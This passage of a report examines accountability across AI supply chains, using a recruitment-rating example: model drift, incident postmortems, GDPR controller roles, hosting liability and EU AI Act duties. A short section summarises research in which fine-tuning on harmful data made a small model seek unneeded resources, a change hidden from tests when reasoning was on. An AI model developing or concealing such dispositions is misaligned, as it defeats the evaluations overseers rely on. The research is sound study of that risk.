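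The researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One change matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, newer model. An application maker that missed the notice would have been using the new model without knowing it. Hourly checks would cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year, which most application makers could afford. They would still have to work out how a change affected their own product.

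In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) examined how OpenAI's chatbots respond to a simulated user who shows signs of delusion. They compared their tests from October 2025 with another group's from August. Both groups used the same 14 opening messages and the same API name for GPT-5. In August, the model showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour, with harmful behaviour including reinforcing a delusion. In October, it showed more helpful than harmful behaviour.

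This was an improvement, but an application maker that had rejected the model in August might not have known about it. Fourteen conversations are a small sample, and the API name included "latest", so customers should expect the model to change.

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (October 2026) found much less change. Researchers asked current chatbots for the same political ratings every day for about a month. For most of the chatbots, ratings of presidential actions given 25 days apart differed by only 0.06 to 0.14 points more than ratings given a day apart. The exception was Mistral's chatbot, where the average difference rose from 0.67 to about 1.0, mostly because of a single change to its system in the middle of the month. The chatbots could search the web, and the study took place during an election campaign, so some of the drift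 may reflect the news.

### Safe parts and unsafe products

Even a stable model can behave differently once other companies have added their own parts. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh use the word *cascade* for the way components of a system affect one another. They give the example of a company's mental health chatbot:

1. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed."
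2. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and working late.
3. An outside AI service reads all this and classifies it as a mental health crisis.
4. The company's server passes a crisis plan to an open-weight model, which writes a therapeutic reply.
5. The employee, who may only have had a bad afternoon, now has a formal report on file.

Each part might pass its own tests, because the database retrieved relevant messages and the model followed the plan it received. Testing the whole chatbot with a message like this one could reveal the overreaction, but might not show which part to change. Testing the finished product therefore protects employees better, but deciding who should correct the fault requires tracing the steps.

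Neumann and Singh did not run an experiment, and they recognise that components can also dampen or cancel one another's effects. For example, an application maker's filter might catch a bad answer before anyone sees it.

Kirgis and colleagues partly tested this by comparing models on the ChatGPT website with what OpenAI's documentation presents as the same models in the API. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website, where it referred users to outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 did slightly worse on the website than through the API. These results suggest that what surrounds a model can make it safer or less safe, although the researchers couldn't confirm that the underlying models were identical.

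*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a more controlled experiment. Kaplan fine-tuned a small Qwen model on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful, and tested it for unrelated problems such as seeking resources it didn't need. With reasoning switched on, the model answered much like one trained only on correct advice, even when 75% of its training examples were harmful, and the change became visible only at 90%.

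When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the same model's behaviour got steadily worse as the share of harmful advice increased. Measurements of the model's internal activity had shown the change all along, but a customer using an API couldn't have made them.

The experiment used small models and deliberately bad training data, so it can't show how often this happens in commercial services. But switching off reasoning is a common way to save time and money. An application maker could test a fine-tuned model with reasoning on, find nothing wrong, and then switch reasoning off to cut the cost of rating each CV. The maker would need to repeat the tests with reasoning off, even though the weights hadn't changed.

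## Interviews and incident reports: how responsibility is handled in practice

Contracts set out what each company owes the others, but they don't show who looks for faults in practice. The two main sources on that are interviews with people who build and buy AI systems and the reports that companies publish after something has gone wrong. Interviewees can speak anonymously about habits that no company would advertise, but researchers can rarely check what they say. Incident reports give dates and causes, but the company at fault usually writes them, and they cover only faults it has noticed and chosen to disclose.

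### Somebody else's job

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people with AI expertise about whether they could prevent harm from the systems they worked on. The participants came from eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects. Widder and Nafus found them through public email addresses, existing contacts, paid recruitment services and referrals. Most interviews lasted about an hour.

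The participants generally accepted that AI could do harm, but thought that dealing with it was someone else's job. Their reasons depended on where they worked in the chain:

- People who made general-purpose tools thought they couldn't control the uses. One compared this to making the machine that makes pipes, which somebody else then turns into gun barrels.
- An engineer who built translation demos from existing components didn't take full responsibility for the software framework, because other people had written it. The engineer expected whoever used the demo next to know about bias, and thought the final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service.
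- A technical lead at a company that made virtual-reality software for defence clients had more control, since staff had met most of the customers in person. But programme managers handled those customers, and the lead was relieved to be able to ignore some of the social questions.

Responsibility therefore moved down the chain towards the client, and even people close to the client passed it to a colleague.

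Widder and Nafus explain this mainly by *modularity*, which means dividing software into parts that people can use without knowing how the other parts work. Modularity makes large programs manageable, but Widder and Nafus argue that engineers extend the habit from code to people, and so see anyone affected by another part of the system as outside their job. Labour is divided in the same way inside companies. Several teams gave ethics paperwork to contractors, and in one case a contractor wrote the first model card. This is a problem for proposals such as Brown's, which would have employers and regulators rely on these documents.

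Growth was another common reason. One participant knew all the current clients but doubted that anyone could keep track of 10,000. This reason is only partly convincing, because a provider that can bill 10,000 customers can also ask them what they use the service for.

Some participants did act. One team, asked to build software that would track garment workers, kept putting the project off until the client withdrew. A participant had watched the client's videos and seen people working from six in the morning until nine at night. Another team removed parts of a toolkit that would have made it easy to turn face detection into face recognition. A third participant's company cancelled a contract after the press reported what the customer was doing with its software. The participant attributed this to bad publicity hurting profits. Publicity is less likely to deter a company that supplies a model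 for recruitment software, since rejected applicants may never learn the company's name.

The study is good evidence of how engineers justify leaving a problem to others, but not of how many do so. All but one of the participants identified as men, none was interviewed as an employer using finished software, and the interviews took place before ChatGPT existed. Modularity may also be partly an excuse. Widder and Nafus thought the translation engineer was sincere and acknowledged that profit matters, but it is hard to separate sincere belief from the profit motive in an interview.

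Later writers have adopted the explanation. Ruster's literature review, *Responsible AI Practices*, lists modularity and the supply-chain metaphor among four common barriers to responsible work on AI. *No One to Blame* (2026), a framework of reasons why accountability for AI fails, cites Widder and Nafus to support its category for gaps between organisations. These works show that the study has been influential, but they add no new observations.

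### What suppliers tell their customers

For a larger and more recent study, *Unpacking Trust Dynamics in the LLM Supply Chain*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 71 people who made, bought or used services based on language models. A product manager at one provider described the same habit that Widder and Nafus had found, in which people trust that a problem is "someone else's problem down the line", so nobody ever deals with it.

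Suppliers explain their models when it helps them sell. A consultant at one provider believed a white paper on how the company developed its model was important in winning over a customer. But an AI developer described a conflict between colleagues who wanted to tell customers more and teams who wanted to protect trade secrets. Two other participants thought a supplier's need to be trusted could lead it to give customers a misleading impression.

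Information can also get lost without anyone hiding it. One provider let customers try unfinished services, and an employee who supported them said somebody should explain all the limits to the testers. There wasn't time in the sessions, so the provider trusted the customer to do it. An AI researcher at another point in the chain complained that some customers and product managers didn't realise how often the parts of a service changed, and so never reconsidered whether to trust it. The experts Brecker interviewed about certification had a similar worry.

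Two-thirds of the customer organisations expressed distrust of language models, often over privacy or errors. People in the chain sometimes relied on a product or company they distrusted, because they had competing interests or no alternative. Some customers trusted a new service because they had dealt with its supplier for years. A product manager at one of them wondered whether this was wise and suggested "trust but verify". Verifying everyone would be a lot of work, because the chains that Balayn and colleagues studied involved more than five organisations and at least 20 individuals.

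The sample is better for learning what suppliers think than what customers experience. Of the 71 participants, 48 worked for two model providers, and only 19 worked for businesses that bought the services. Three of the five researchers also list an affiliation with ServiceNow, a software company that sells such services. The researchers recruited participants partly through their own professional network, which probably helped them get access but may have made some people less frank. None of the interviewees had been rejected by a business using the software.

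### Three faults in Claude

In August and early September 2025, three separate faults made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's account of them is unusually useful because customers could buy access to the same models through several channels, and the faults affected some channels more than others.

The first fault sent some requests to servers set up for a different context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August. The second fault, a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips, put odd characters into some answers. The third was a bug in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip. The bug interfered with the choice of the next token and affected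 Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Customers who bought Claude through a cloud marketplace were much less exposed. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) reports that the routing fault affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and less than 0.0004% of requests on Google's Vertex AI. The fault that produced odd characters affected neither platform. If an application maker had sent 10,000 CVs to Sonnet 4 at the worst time, about 1,600 would have gone to the wrong servers at the 16% rate, compared with 18 at Bedrock's peak rate and probably none on Vertex AI. Not every misdirected CV would have been rated worse, but an employer could have got different results for the same applicants depending on where its software supplier bought the model.

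Users noticed a drop in Claude's quality before Anthropic did. The first complaints, in early August, looked like the usual ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reported that by the end of the month developers were posting examples on Reddit, X and YouTube, and that some suspected Anthropic of throttling the results or quietly changing its models. Anthropic denied ever lowering quality because of demand or server load. Users could not check this, because a routing fault and a deliberate switch to a cheaper model can look much the same from outside.

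Only Anthropic could find the causes, and it struggled to do so. In the report, which Willison quoted at length, Anthropic admitted that its evaluations had missed the decline. Its privacy controls also limited when engineers could look at users' conversations. These controls protect an applicant who doesn't want strangers reading their CV, but they also make it harder to discover that the model is misreading the CV.

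The first fault began on 5 August. Anthropic opened a public incident in early September and published the full report on 17 September, 43 days after the fault began. In its notices, collected in *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for reports that had helped isolate the bugs.

Those notices list only Anthropic's own services as affected, so an application maker on Bedrock could reasonably have concluded that it was unaffected. Anthropic also marked the incident as resolved on 17 September, although it reported that the repair didn't reach all of Bedrock until the 18th. This probably did little damage because so few requests were involved. With a more serious fault, however, the same gap could leave marketplace customers uninformed, because they don't check the status page of the company that knows about the fault.

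### When the product changes but the model doesn't

In spring 2026 Anthropic had another run of complaints, this time about Claude Code, its programming agent. It traced them to three changes in the product, the first in early March. On 26 March, a bug began making the agent discard its earlier reasoning mid-session. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words and the text between steps to 25.

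According to InfoQ (2026), weeks of internal testing had found nothing wrong with the instruction. Broader tests during the investigation showed that it lowered quality by 3%, and Anthropic withdrew it after four days. LeadDev, a site for engineering managers, reported that the underlying model was unaffected throughout, so testing only the model would not have revealed the fault. The equivalent in recruitment would be an application maker that shortened its prompt and made the ratings worse.

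One customer, the chip maker AMD, collected its own evidence. A director there analysed 234,760 of the agent's actions and found that it was reading less and stopping too early. Rentier Digital, a blog that relied partly on reporting by The Register, reports that the director's team moved to another supplier. Anthropic disputed some of the analysis. Even so, a large technology company could measure the decline and leave well before Anthropic published its explanation in April, about seven weeks after the first change. A small employer lacks the records and staff to do this.

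Complete failures are easier to deal with, because a program that receives an error message can try again or alert someone, whereas it will pass a plausible wrong rating on to the recruiter. On 10 January 2026, requests to the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a very large context window began to fail more often than usual. *Elevated error rates on Sonnet 4.5 1M context* (2026) shows that Anthropic had identified the problem 27 minutes after its first notice and resolved it after 68. The incident was minor, and the notices don't give its cause.

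### Trouble in between

Some faults come from software between the customer and the host. One such program, LiteLLM, lets a company send requests to many models through one interface. It often runs on the customer's own computers, unlike a router that another company operates.

Between 4 and 10 July 2026, two versions of LiteLLM interfered with *prompt caching* for Claude Code sessions that ran through Bedrock. Caching lets a host reuse its work on text that appears at the start of many requests, and the host usually charges less for that text. The answers were still correct, but by LiteLLM's own account, the share of text that customers could reuse fell from about 90% to between 25% and 45%, and their daily spending doubled or tripled.

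To see why the bills rose so much, suppose reused text costs a tenth of the normal price. When 90% of the input is reused, the customer pays 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 19% of the full price. At 35% reuse, the customer pays 0.35 × 0.1 + 0.65 = 68.5%, or 3.6 times as much for the same input.

Neither Anthropic nor Amazon had done anything wrong, and both would have seen only ordinary requests. A customer that compared its bill with its usage could have told that something had changed, but might well have blamed the host.

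LiteLLM was also used to steal credentials early in 2026. Cesarano and Monperrus describe how attackers used a compromised component in the system that builds and publishes the program to release a version with a hidden back door. This version stole passwords and keys for cloud accounts and servers. The stolen credentials might open the account where an application maker keeps its CVs. The host would struggle to notice, because a thief with a genuine key looks like the customer. An employer could have checked the model developer and the host thoroughly without hearing of LiteLLM.

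The table compares the failures for which there is a reasonably full timeline.

| Failure | Who noticed | Who could diagnose it | How long it lasted | What customers were told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Claude faults, 2025 | Users | Anthropic | About a month for the routing fault, longer on Bedrock | Short notices from early September, then a full report |
| Claude Code changes, 2026 | Users, including AMD | Anthropic | Early March to 20 April, for all three changes together | A full report after the repairs |
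| Sonnet 4.5 errors, January 2026 | Not public | Anthropic | 68 minutes from the first notice | Five short notices without a cause |
| LiteLLM caching, July 2026 | Customers, at least in part | LiteLLM, or a customer able to inspect its code | Six days | A report with the cause and the versions affected |

Three of the four cases come from Anthropic, which published detailed explanations, whereas none of the four providers that Chauvin and colleagues asked about suspected changes gave any details. The table doesn't show that Anthropic's services are the least reliable, because it can't include companies that never look for quality faults or never admit to them.

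Participants interviewed by Balayn and colleagues described customers who didn't know when a service had changed, and the incident reports show that the supplier sometimes doesn't know either.

### Recourse, repair, reparation and prevention

After a fault is found, someone still has to decide what should be done for the people it harmed. Hopkins and colleagues, in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, distinguish four responses. *Recourse* stops the harm, which either the responsible party or the victim may be able to do. *Repair* corrects the harm and aims to put the victim back where they were. *Reparation* is compensation. *Prevention* deals with a harm before it happens.

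Each of these has to be technically and legally possible, and the companies whose help it needs have to agree or be forced to help.

The main example is an invented hospital. One company supplies software that turns doctors' speech into text, and another supplies a model that uses patients' records to estimate their risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The speech company releases an update that is better overall but worse at recognizing a few medical terms spoken in certain accents. The records become less accurate, and the sepsis model misses high-risk patients. Its maker loses several hospitals as customers because of a company it may not know exists.

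Hopkins and colleagues consider how this would work in different markets. If one company sold everything, it could trace and repair the fault by itself, but would have little reason to admit it or pay compensation. Competition among many small companies could make recourse easier, because the hospital could easily switch to another sepsis model. But it could also make repair harder, because the new model might depend on the same faulty transcripts, and the hospital might never find out why it was no better.

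This is a thought experiment, and Hopkins and colleagues did no interviews or fieldwork to test it. The four categories are still helpful for the rejected applicant, because different companies would have to provide each response:

| Response | What it would mean for the applicant | Who could provide it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recourse | The rating stops counting against them | The employer | The applicant may not know that there was a rating |
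| Repair | They get the consideration they should have had | The employer; the application maker, host or developer would have to correct the fault | Someone else may already have the job |
| Reparation | They receive compensation | The employer, or a supplier if the law makes it pay | Showing what the error cost them |
| Prevention | They never get the wrong rating | All four companies | Each can test only some of the causes |

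Recourse is the easiest part of accountability to put into practice. A recruiter can ignore the model's label and read the CV without knowing anything about the model or asking the supplier for permission.

Repair needs more information. If the routing fault of August 2025 had affected the ratings, an application maker couldn't have worked out from Anthropic's percentages which CVs had gone to the wrong servers. It could have rated them all again at little expense, since 10,000 CVs would cost $165 at the invented price used earlier. But it would have had to learn about the fault, connect it with its own product and tell the employer, and the employer would have had to be willing to reopen its decisions.

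Reparation depends mostly on the law, because the applicant has no contract with any of the suppliers. Without a legal duty, the employer might apologise and pay nothing.

To prevent faults, the companies need to test more than the model. When Anthropic promised better evaluations after the 2025 faults, the programmer Mike Hearn objected that the company seemed to lack ordinary automated tests of its code. InfoQ quoted his comment. Application makers and employers also need to test, because they can introduce faults of their own.

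Employers have a particular reason to check the ratings that recruitment software gives applicants. Users noticed the faults in Claude because they could see its answers, and LiteLLM's customers could see their bills. Rejected applicants usually can't see their own ratings or anyone else's, so their complaints are unlikely to reveal a fault in the software. The employer could instead have a recruiter read a random sample of the applications with low ratings. If 5% of those ratings were wrong and the recruiter could recognise the mistakes, reading 60 applications would give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

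## Data protection and intermediary law: who answers for the processing

Rejected job applicants usually can't see how software rated them, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain largely kept after leaving the EU, lets them demand a copy of the information an organisation holds about them. The GDPR covers almost anything an organisation does with personal data, from storing a CV to training a model on it, all of which counts as *processing*. A company's role in each piece of processing determines whether it has to answer the applicant.

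### Controllers and processors

A *controller* decides why and how to process personal data. A *processor* processes the data for a controller, following its instructions. Companies that make these decisions together are *joint controllers*.

| | Controller | Joint controllers | Processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides | The purpose and the essential means | The same, together | Practical details |
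| Main duties | Have a lawful basis, inform people, answer their requests, keep data secure, document compliance | The same, divided by an open arrangement | Follow documented instructions, keep data secure, help the controller answer requests |
| Who answers the applicant | The controller | Any of them | The controller, with the processor's help |

Every supplier decides something about how its service works, so the law has to separate essential decisions from practical details. Under *Ansvarsroller enligt GDPR vid finjustering av AI-applikationer* (2026), guidance from Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, essential decisions include which data to use, whose data to use and how long to keep them, while the choice of hardware is a practical detail.

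A company can be a processor for one activity and a controller for another. It can also be neither, like a shop that passes on another company's AI application without handling the customer's data. The developer of an open-weight model would normally be neither when somebody else runs the model to rate a CV.

### The case against the usual labels

Contracts for AI services usually name the customer as the controller and the supplier as the processor. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Service: Legal Responsibilities, Liabilities, and Policy Challenges*, Cobbe and Singh (2021) argue that the supplier is often a joint controller for parts of the processing.

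Their later paper with Veale gives the main reasons. A supplier that uses customers' data to improve its own service has a purpose of its own, whatever the contract says. It also usually has more power over the product than the customer does, so it hardly resembles a processor acting on a controller's instructions.

The argument draws on rulings by the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice:

- In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), a German education company ran a Facebook page. Facebook collected data about the visitors and gave the company anonymous statistics. The Court held that the company was a joint controller, although it never saw the visitors' personal data.
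- In *Jehovan todistajat* (2018), members of a religious community took notes while preaching from door to door. The community could be a joint controller without having access to the notes.
- In *Fashion ID* (2019), an online clothes shop put Facebook's "Like" button on its website, and the button sent visitors' data to Facebook. The shop was a joint controller for collecting and sending the data, but not for what Facebook did with them afterwards.

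Influence can therefore make a company a controller even if it never sees the data, but only for the stages it influences. The Court has also consistently given the facts more weight than the contract. A model developer that can't look into its customers' Bedrock accounts has a good argument that it isn't a controller, but its lack of access isn't conclusive.

These rulings fit AI services imperfectly. In the two Facebook cases, Facebook was clearly a controller, and the dispute was about the smaller company using its service. With AI services, the customer's role is fairly clear, and the dispute is about the supplier. If influence is enough to make a company a controller, that should apply to suppliers too, but the Court wasn't deciding that question. It is also unclear how much influence is enough. In *Fashion ID and Decisively Influencing Facebook Plugins*, De Hert and Bouchagiar (2021)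 trace how the test moved from deciding to influencing, and then to "decisive" influence, and ask whether it makes innocent parties responsible.

### What British auditors found

Between August 2023 and May 2024, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) audited companies that sell AI recruitment tools. The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) reports that several had wrongly called themselves processors, and that some had tried to pass all responsibility for compliance to the recruiters.

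One company had built a database of candidates from public profiles and bought data before it had any clients. In its contracts, it was listed as a processor and the recruiters as controllers. The ICO disagreed, because recruiters can't control processing that took place before anyone hired the company. Another company reused candidates' data to develop its products without mentioning this in its contracts.

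The ICO accepts that a vendor of AI recruitment tools is a processor only if recruiters have meaningful control over the purpose and means of the processing, and the vendor doesn't reuse the data for its own purposes. It praised vendors that gave each recruiter a separate version of the tool, trained only on that recruiter's candidates. A vendor that uses all its clients' data to train one central model would probably be a controller. *AI in recruitment*, a June 2026 commentary on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, described vendors' supposed "upstream neutrality" as largely an illusion.

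The companies agreed to the audits, so the findings can't show how common the mistake is. The ICO also excluded generative AI from them. But the audits are good evidence that a contract can misstate the roles, and that the mistake may go unnoticed until a regulator checks.

### Two sets of terms

Suppose two companies, A and B, sell identical recruitment software. A's terms let it train its rating model on applicants' CVs. B's terms forbid training and require B to delete each CV when the employer no longer needs it. The large model developers promise business customers not to train on their data by default, so the application maker may well be the company in the chain most likely to train on it.

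When either product rates a CV, the usual view is that the employer is the controller and the software company is its processor. When A then trains its model, it becomes a controller for the training because it is pursuing its own purpose. Some companies told the ICO that such a developer should still count as a processor, because its customers also benefit from a better model. The ICO rejects this argument in *Allocating controllership across the generative AI supply chain*.

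A therefore needs its own lawful basis for the training and has to inform the applicants. The employer also has to agree to hand over the CVs for the new purpose. Juliussen (2026) similarly warns in *The AIaaS component* that reusing data to develop models may need a separate legal basis.

The applicant's rights then differ as follows:

| Right | B (training forbidden) | A (training allowed) |
|---|---|---|
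| Access | The employer must supply the CV, the rating and information about who received them | The same, and A must disclose what it keeps for training |
| Correction | The employer must correct inaccurate data | The same, and A must correct its own copy |
| Objection | The employer must consider an objection to the rating | The same, and A must consider an objection to the training |
| Compensation | From the employer, or from B if it broke a processor's duties or ignored instructions | The same, and from A if unlawful training caused harm |

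The right to object listed in the table applies when a company relies on *legitimate interests*, a legal basis that allows processing without consent if the company's reasons outweigh the person's interests and rights. The recruitment companies that acted as controllers generally relied on this basis, though the ICO found that they hadn't always weighed their reasons against those interests and rights. After an objection, the controller must stop the processing unless it can show compelling reasons to continue.

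The extra rights against A help a rejected applicant less than they appear to, because they concern the training, which happens after the rating. If an applicant persuaded A to remove their CV from the training data, they would still be rated "Not a Match".

Correction also has limits. An employer would have to correct a wrong date or text the software garbled, but might argue that the rating is an opinion. If A has already trained its model on the CV, correcting the stored copy doesn't change the weights. The law may still treat the weights as personal data. According to *Opinion 28/2024* from the EDPB, the board of European data protection regulators, this depends on the particular model.

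The right of access could help the applicant more, because it can reveal the rating and the companies involved. Cobbe and colleagues note that people have a right to know who received their data, but that a controller that doesn't know can name categories of recipients instead. An employer whose software uses a router might therefore answer only "AI service providers". The employer normally has a month to reply, and by then a host that keeps prompts for 30 days may have deleted the prompt it received.

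Joint controllership for the rating itself would make a bigger difference. The applicant could then send a request to either company without working out how they had divided their duties. If both were responsible for unlawful processing, the applicant could also claim full compensation from either one. Liability limits in the companies' contracts wouldn't bind the applicant, who never agreed to them.

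### A supplier that keeps nothing

B neither keeps the CVs for itself nor learns from them, so it can argue strongly that it is only a processor. But under the ICO's reasoning, B could still be a joint controller if it developed the model. In August 2024, the ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* argued that the developer of a closed model chooses the training data, the design and the safeguards, and so partly decides in advance how the model will process data for customers. A customer that can't examine or change those decisions may lack real control over the processing.

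Technology companies replied that developers don't have enough influence over why and how customers use their models. CIPL (2024), a think tank on information policy, compared models to the algorithms in other software sold as a service and warned against assuming that the developer of a closed model is a joint controller. In *Do you agree with the analysis presented in the call for evidence?*, the law firm Cripps suggested that dividing the duties among so many companies could be unworkable.

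Cobbe and colleagues share some of this worry. Joint controllers have to agree who does what, and companies in an AI supply chain may not know of each other. Another respondent warned the ICO that the stronger company might push its duties onto the weaker one. The ICO kept its position and emphasised that joint controllers needn't have equal responsibility.

IMY is closer to the suppliers' view. It starts from the position that a customer using an AI application in its own work is the controller, and that a supplier running the application may be a processor. However, IMY was advising a company that builds on other people's models, so it didn't have to consider a developer that had chosen the training data.

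The ICO's argument is hard to confine to AI, because anyone who writes complex software makes decisions that affect how customers later process data. It is more persuasive when the supplier keeps changing the model while customers use it. Both views are regulators' guidance, which a court could reject, and under both, the answer depends on the facts of each case.

The most useful fact is what the supplier does with the CV after the model has processed it. If the supplier deletes it immediately, it probably has no purpose of its own. A promise not to train on the CV isn't enough to show this, because the supplier may still keep prompts for 30 days to look for misuse. In that case it has decided why to keep them and for how long, so it may well be a controller for the monitoring, as Javadi and colleagues expected. The supplier could reply that security checks are part of the service the customer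 ordered.

Javadi and colleagues expected that a provider acting as a controller for the monitoring would need explicit consent to process sensitive information, such as a disability mentioned in a CV. But the provider might be unable to identify the people concerned without first processing their data.

It also matters whether the customer can give meaningful instructions. An employer that can choose the model version and edit the skills and weights has more control than one that can only accept a standard product. The supplier must give the employer enough information to check that the processing is lawful. A host that runs an open-weight model of the customer's choice and deletes every prompt is probably the clearest example of a processor among AI services. A recruitment company that trains one model on every client's applicants is clearly a controller for that training.

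One company can be both a controller and a processor. *Who is responsible for personal data when an AI model is fine-tuned?* (2026), a summary of IMY's guidance by the Swedish law firm Fylgia, therefore cautions that a standard agreement naming the supplier as processor for everything may not be enough.

### Is an AI supplier a host?

Cobbe and Singh's second question is about customers who break the law. EU law protects companies that merely transmit or store other people's material. A web host isn't liable for an illegal page it doesn't know about, as long as it removes the page quickly once it finds out. These rules come from the e-Commerce Directive of 2000 and are now in the Digital Services Act.

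Cobbe and Singh conclude that AI suppliers don't have the protection given to hosts. As Javadi and colleagues had explained, it is meant for passive, technical storage, whereas an AI supplier provides a model that classifies, predicts or decides. The protection also covers only information that users provide, so a CV rating falls outside it because the model produces the rating. A cloud company that only stores an employer's CV files has a much better claim to be a host.

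Routers probably don't qualify for the exemption for mere carriers of information, because it doesn't apply to a company that selects who receives a transmission, and a router's main job is to select a model or host.

On 16 June 2026, the Court of Justice narrowed the liability exemption for hosts in two joined French cases. One concerned Coyote, an app drivers use to warn each other about road conditions and roadside checks. According to De Bandt's *Joined cases WebGroup (C-188/24) and Coyote (C-190/24)*, a provider may still categorise and index what users send, but it can lose the exemption if its algorithms determine, in its own interest, whether, how and in what order other people see the information.

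Neither case involved an AI supplier, but the ruling probably makes the exemption harder for AI suppliers to claim, because a model that writes a rating has more control over the content than an algorithm that decides which warnings drivers see. The Court was interpreting the older directive, but the law firm Matheson, in its commentary *CJEU clarifies the limits of the hosting safe harbour for online platforms*, expects the ruling to have important implications for the Digital Services Act too.

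The Digital Services Act has partly removed one reason for providers to stay ignorant of illegal material on their services. Under Article 7, a provider doesn't lose its protection from liability merely because it looks for such material voluntarily and in good faith, but it still has to act on anything illegal it finds.

Even a supplier that qualified as a host would have to obey data protection law. In *Russmedia*, decided on 2 December 2025, an anonymous advertisement on a Romanian online marketplace had falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's summary of the ruling (2025), an online marketplace is a controller, possibly a joint one, if it processes the personal data in users' advertisements for its own commercial purposes, and it can't use the hosting exemption to avoid its duties under the GDPR.

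Woods (2025), in *Image rights and false claims*, notes that commentators disagree about how far the judgment applies to other situations. The Court required marketplaces to check advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them. That duty may not apply to an AI service, because the service returns its answer to one customer. The reasoning about commercial purposes applies more easily, and it would count against a supplier that trains on applicants' CVs.

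An AI supplier that loses the exemption loses a defence, but this alone doesn't make it liable for what its customers do. The applicant still has to find a law under which the supplier has an obligation to them.

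## The EU AI Act, product liability and the courts

Two newer EU laws apply directly to AI suppliers. The AI Act sets out what companies have to do before anything goes wrong, and the revised Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation afterwards. Together they cover most of the companies in a supply chain. But the AI Act gives a rejected job applicant few rights, and the Directive doesn't cover the harm a rejection usually causes.

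### Roles under the AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for AI models and for the products built on them. A *general-purpose AI model*, such as GPT or Claude, can do many kinds of task, and other companies can build it into their products. An *AI system* is a product that people use, such as recruitment software. The *provider* of either is normally the company that develops it and puts it on the market under its own name, and the *deployer* is the organisation that uses the system.

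The strictest duties concern *high-risk* systems. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, these include software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. A provider can argue that its product is not high-risk because it only does minor preparatory work, but not if the product profiles people. Rating someone's CV almost certainly counts as profiling.

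In the recruitment example, the roles are as follows:

| Party | Role under the Act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, publish a summary of the training data |
| Host | None of its own if it only runs the model, but a supplier to the application maker | Agree in writing what help it will give |
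| Application maker | Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, check data quality, test accuracy, keep records, make human oversight possible |
| Employer | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep logs, tell applicants about it |
| Applicant | Affected person | None; may ask the employer for an explanation and complain to a regulator |

The host's position is the least clear. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) sorts companies into developers of foundation models, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. A company that only runs someone else's model fits none of these categories, and neither does a router.

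The application maker has the heaviest duties, which seems right, because it chose the model, wrote the prompt and decided to sell the result to employers. It also certifies its own product, since the Act doesn't require an outside body to check recruitment software.

### What developers must tell their customers

Article 53, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, requires the developer of a general-purpose model to inform companies that build on it. The information must be enough for them to understand what the model can and can't do and to meet their own duties under the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 12* lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policy and release date. The developer must also describe the type and origin of the training data and how it selected and cleaned that data.

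The minimum doesn't include the results of bias tests. Regulators can request a longer file, which must cover any methods the developer used to detect bias in its data, but the application maker has no right to see that file. The general duty may well require more than the minimum, because an application maker can hardly guard against discrimination without knowing about weaknesses the developer has already found. However, the developer decides what to send, and the application maker may not notice what is missing.

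Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to provide this information, unless the model is powerful enough for the Act to class it as a systemic risk. They still have to publish a summary of the training data.

### When a customer becomes the provider

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a customer that fine-tunes a model becomes its provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than one-third of the computing power that went into training the original.

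The computing power needed to train a given model is roughly proportional to the number of tokens. If a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, an application maker would have to fine-tune it on more than 5 trillion to cross the threshold. At 3,000 tokens per CV, that is about 1.7 billion CVs. Almost no recruitment company will become the provider of a model in this way.

Changing a system's purpose has a much bigger effect, although it may take no technical work. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a company that licenses a general-purpose chat system and sends it CVs through an API, with a prompt asking for a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though the underlying model is unchanged.

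Under the wording in activeMind.legal's *Article 25*, employers also become providers if they put their own name on a high-risk system, substantially modify one, or change the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

In another of Schnurr's examples, a retailer buys software that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then uses it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. If the vendor's original assessment didn't allow for these changes, the retailer has probably become the provider of a new system and has to assess it again.

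Smaller changes are harder to judge. The retailer might only adjust the scoring weights and lower the cut-off, using controls the vendor supplied. PageUp's customers can also edit weights, so this could easily happen. Schnurr thinks much depends on what the vendor's assessment covered. Assessing a wide range of settings is more work for the vendor, but assessing a narrow range leaves customers to reassess the system when they go beyond it.

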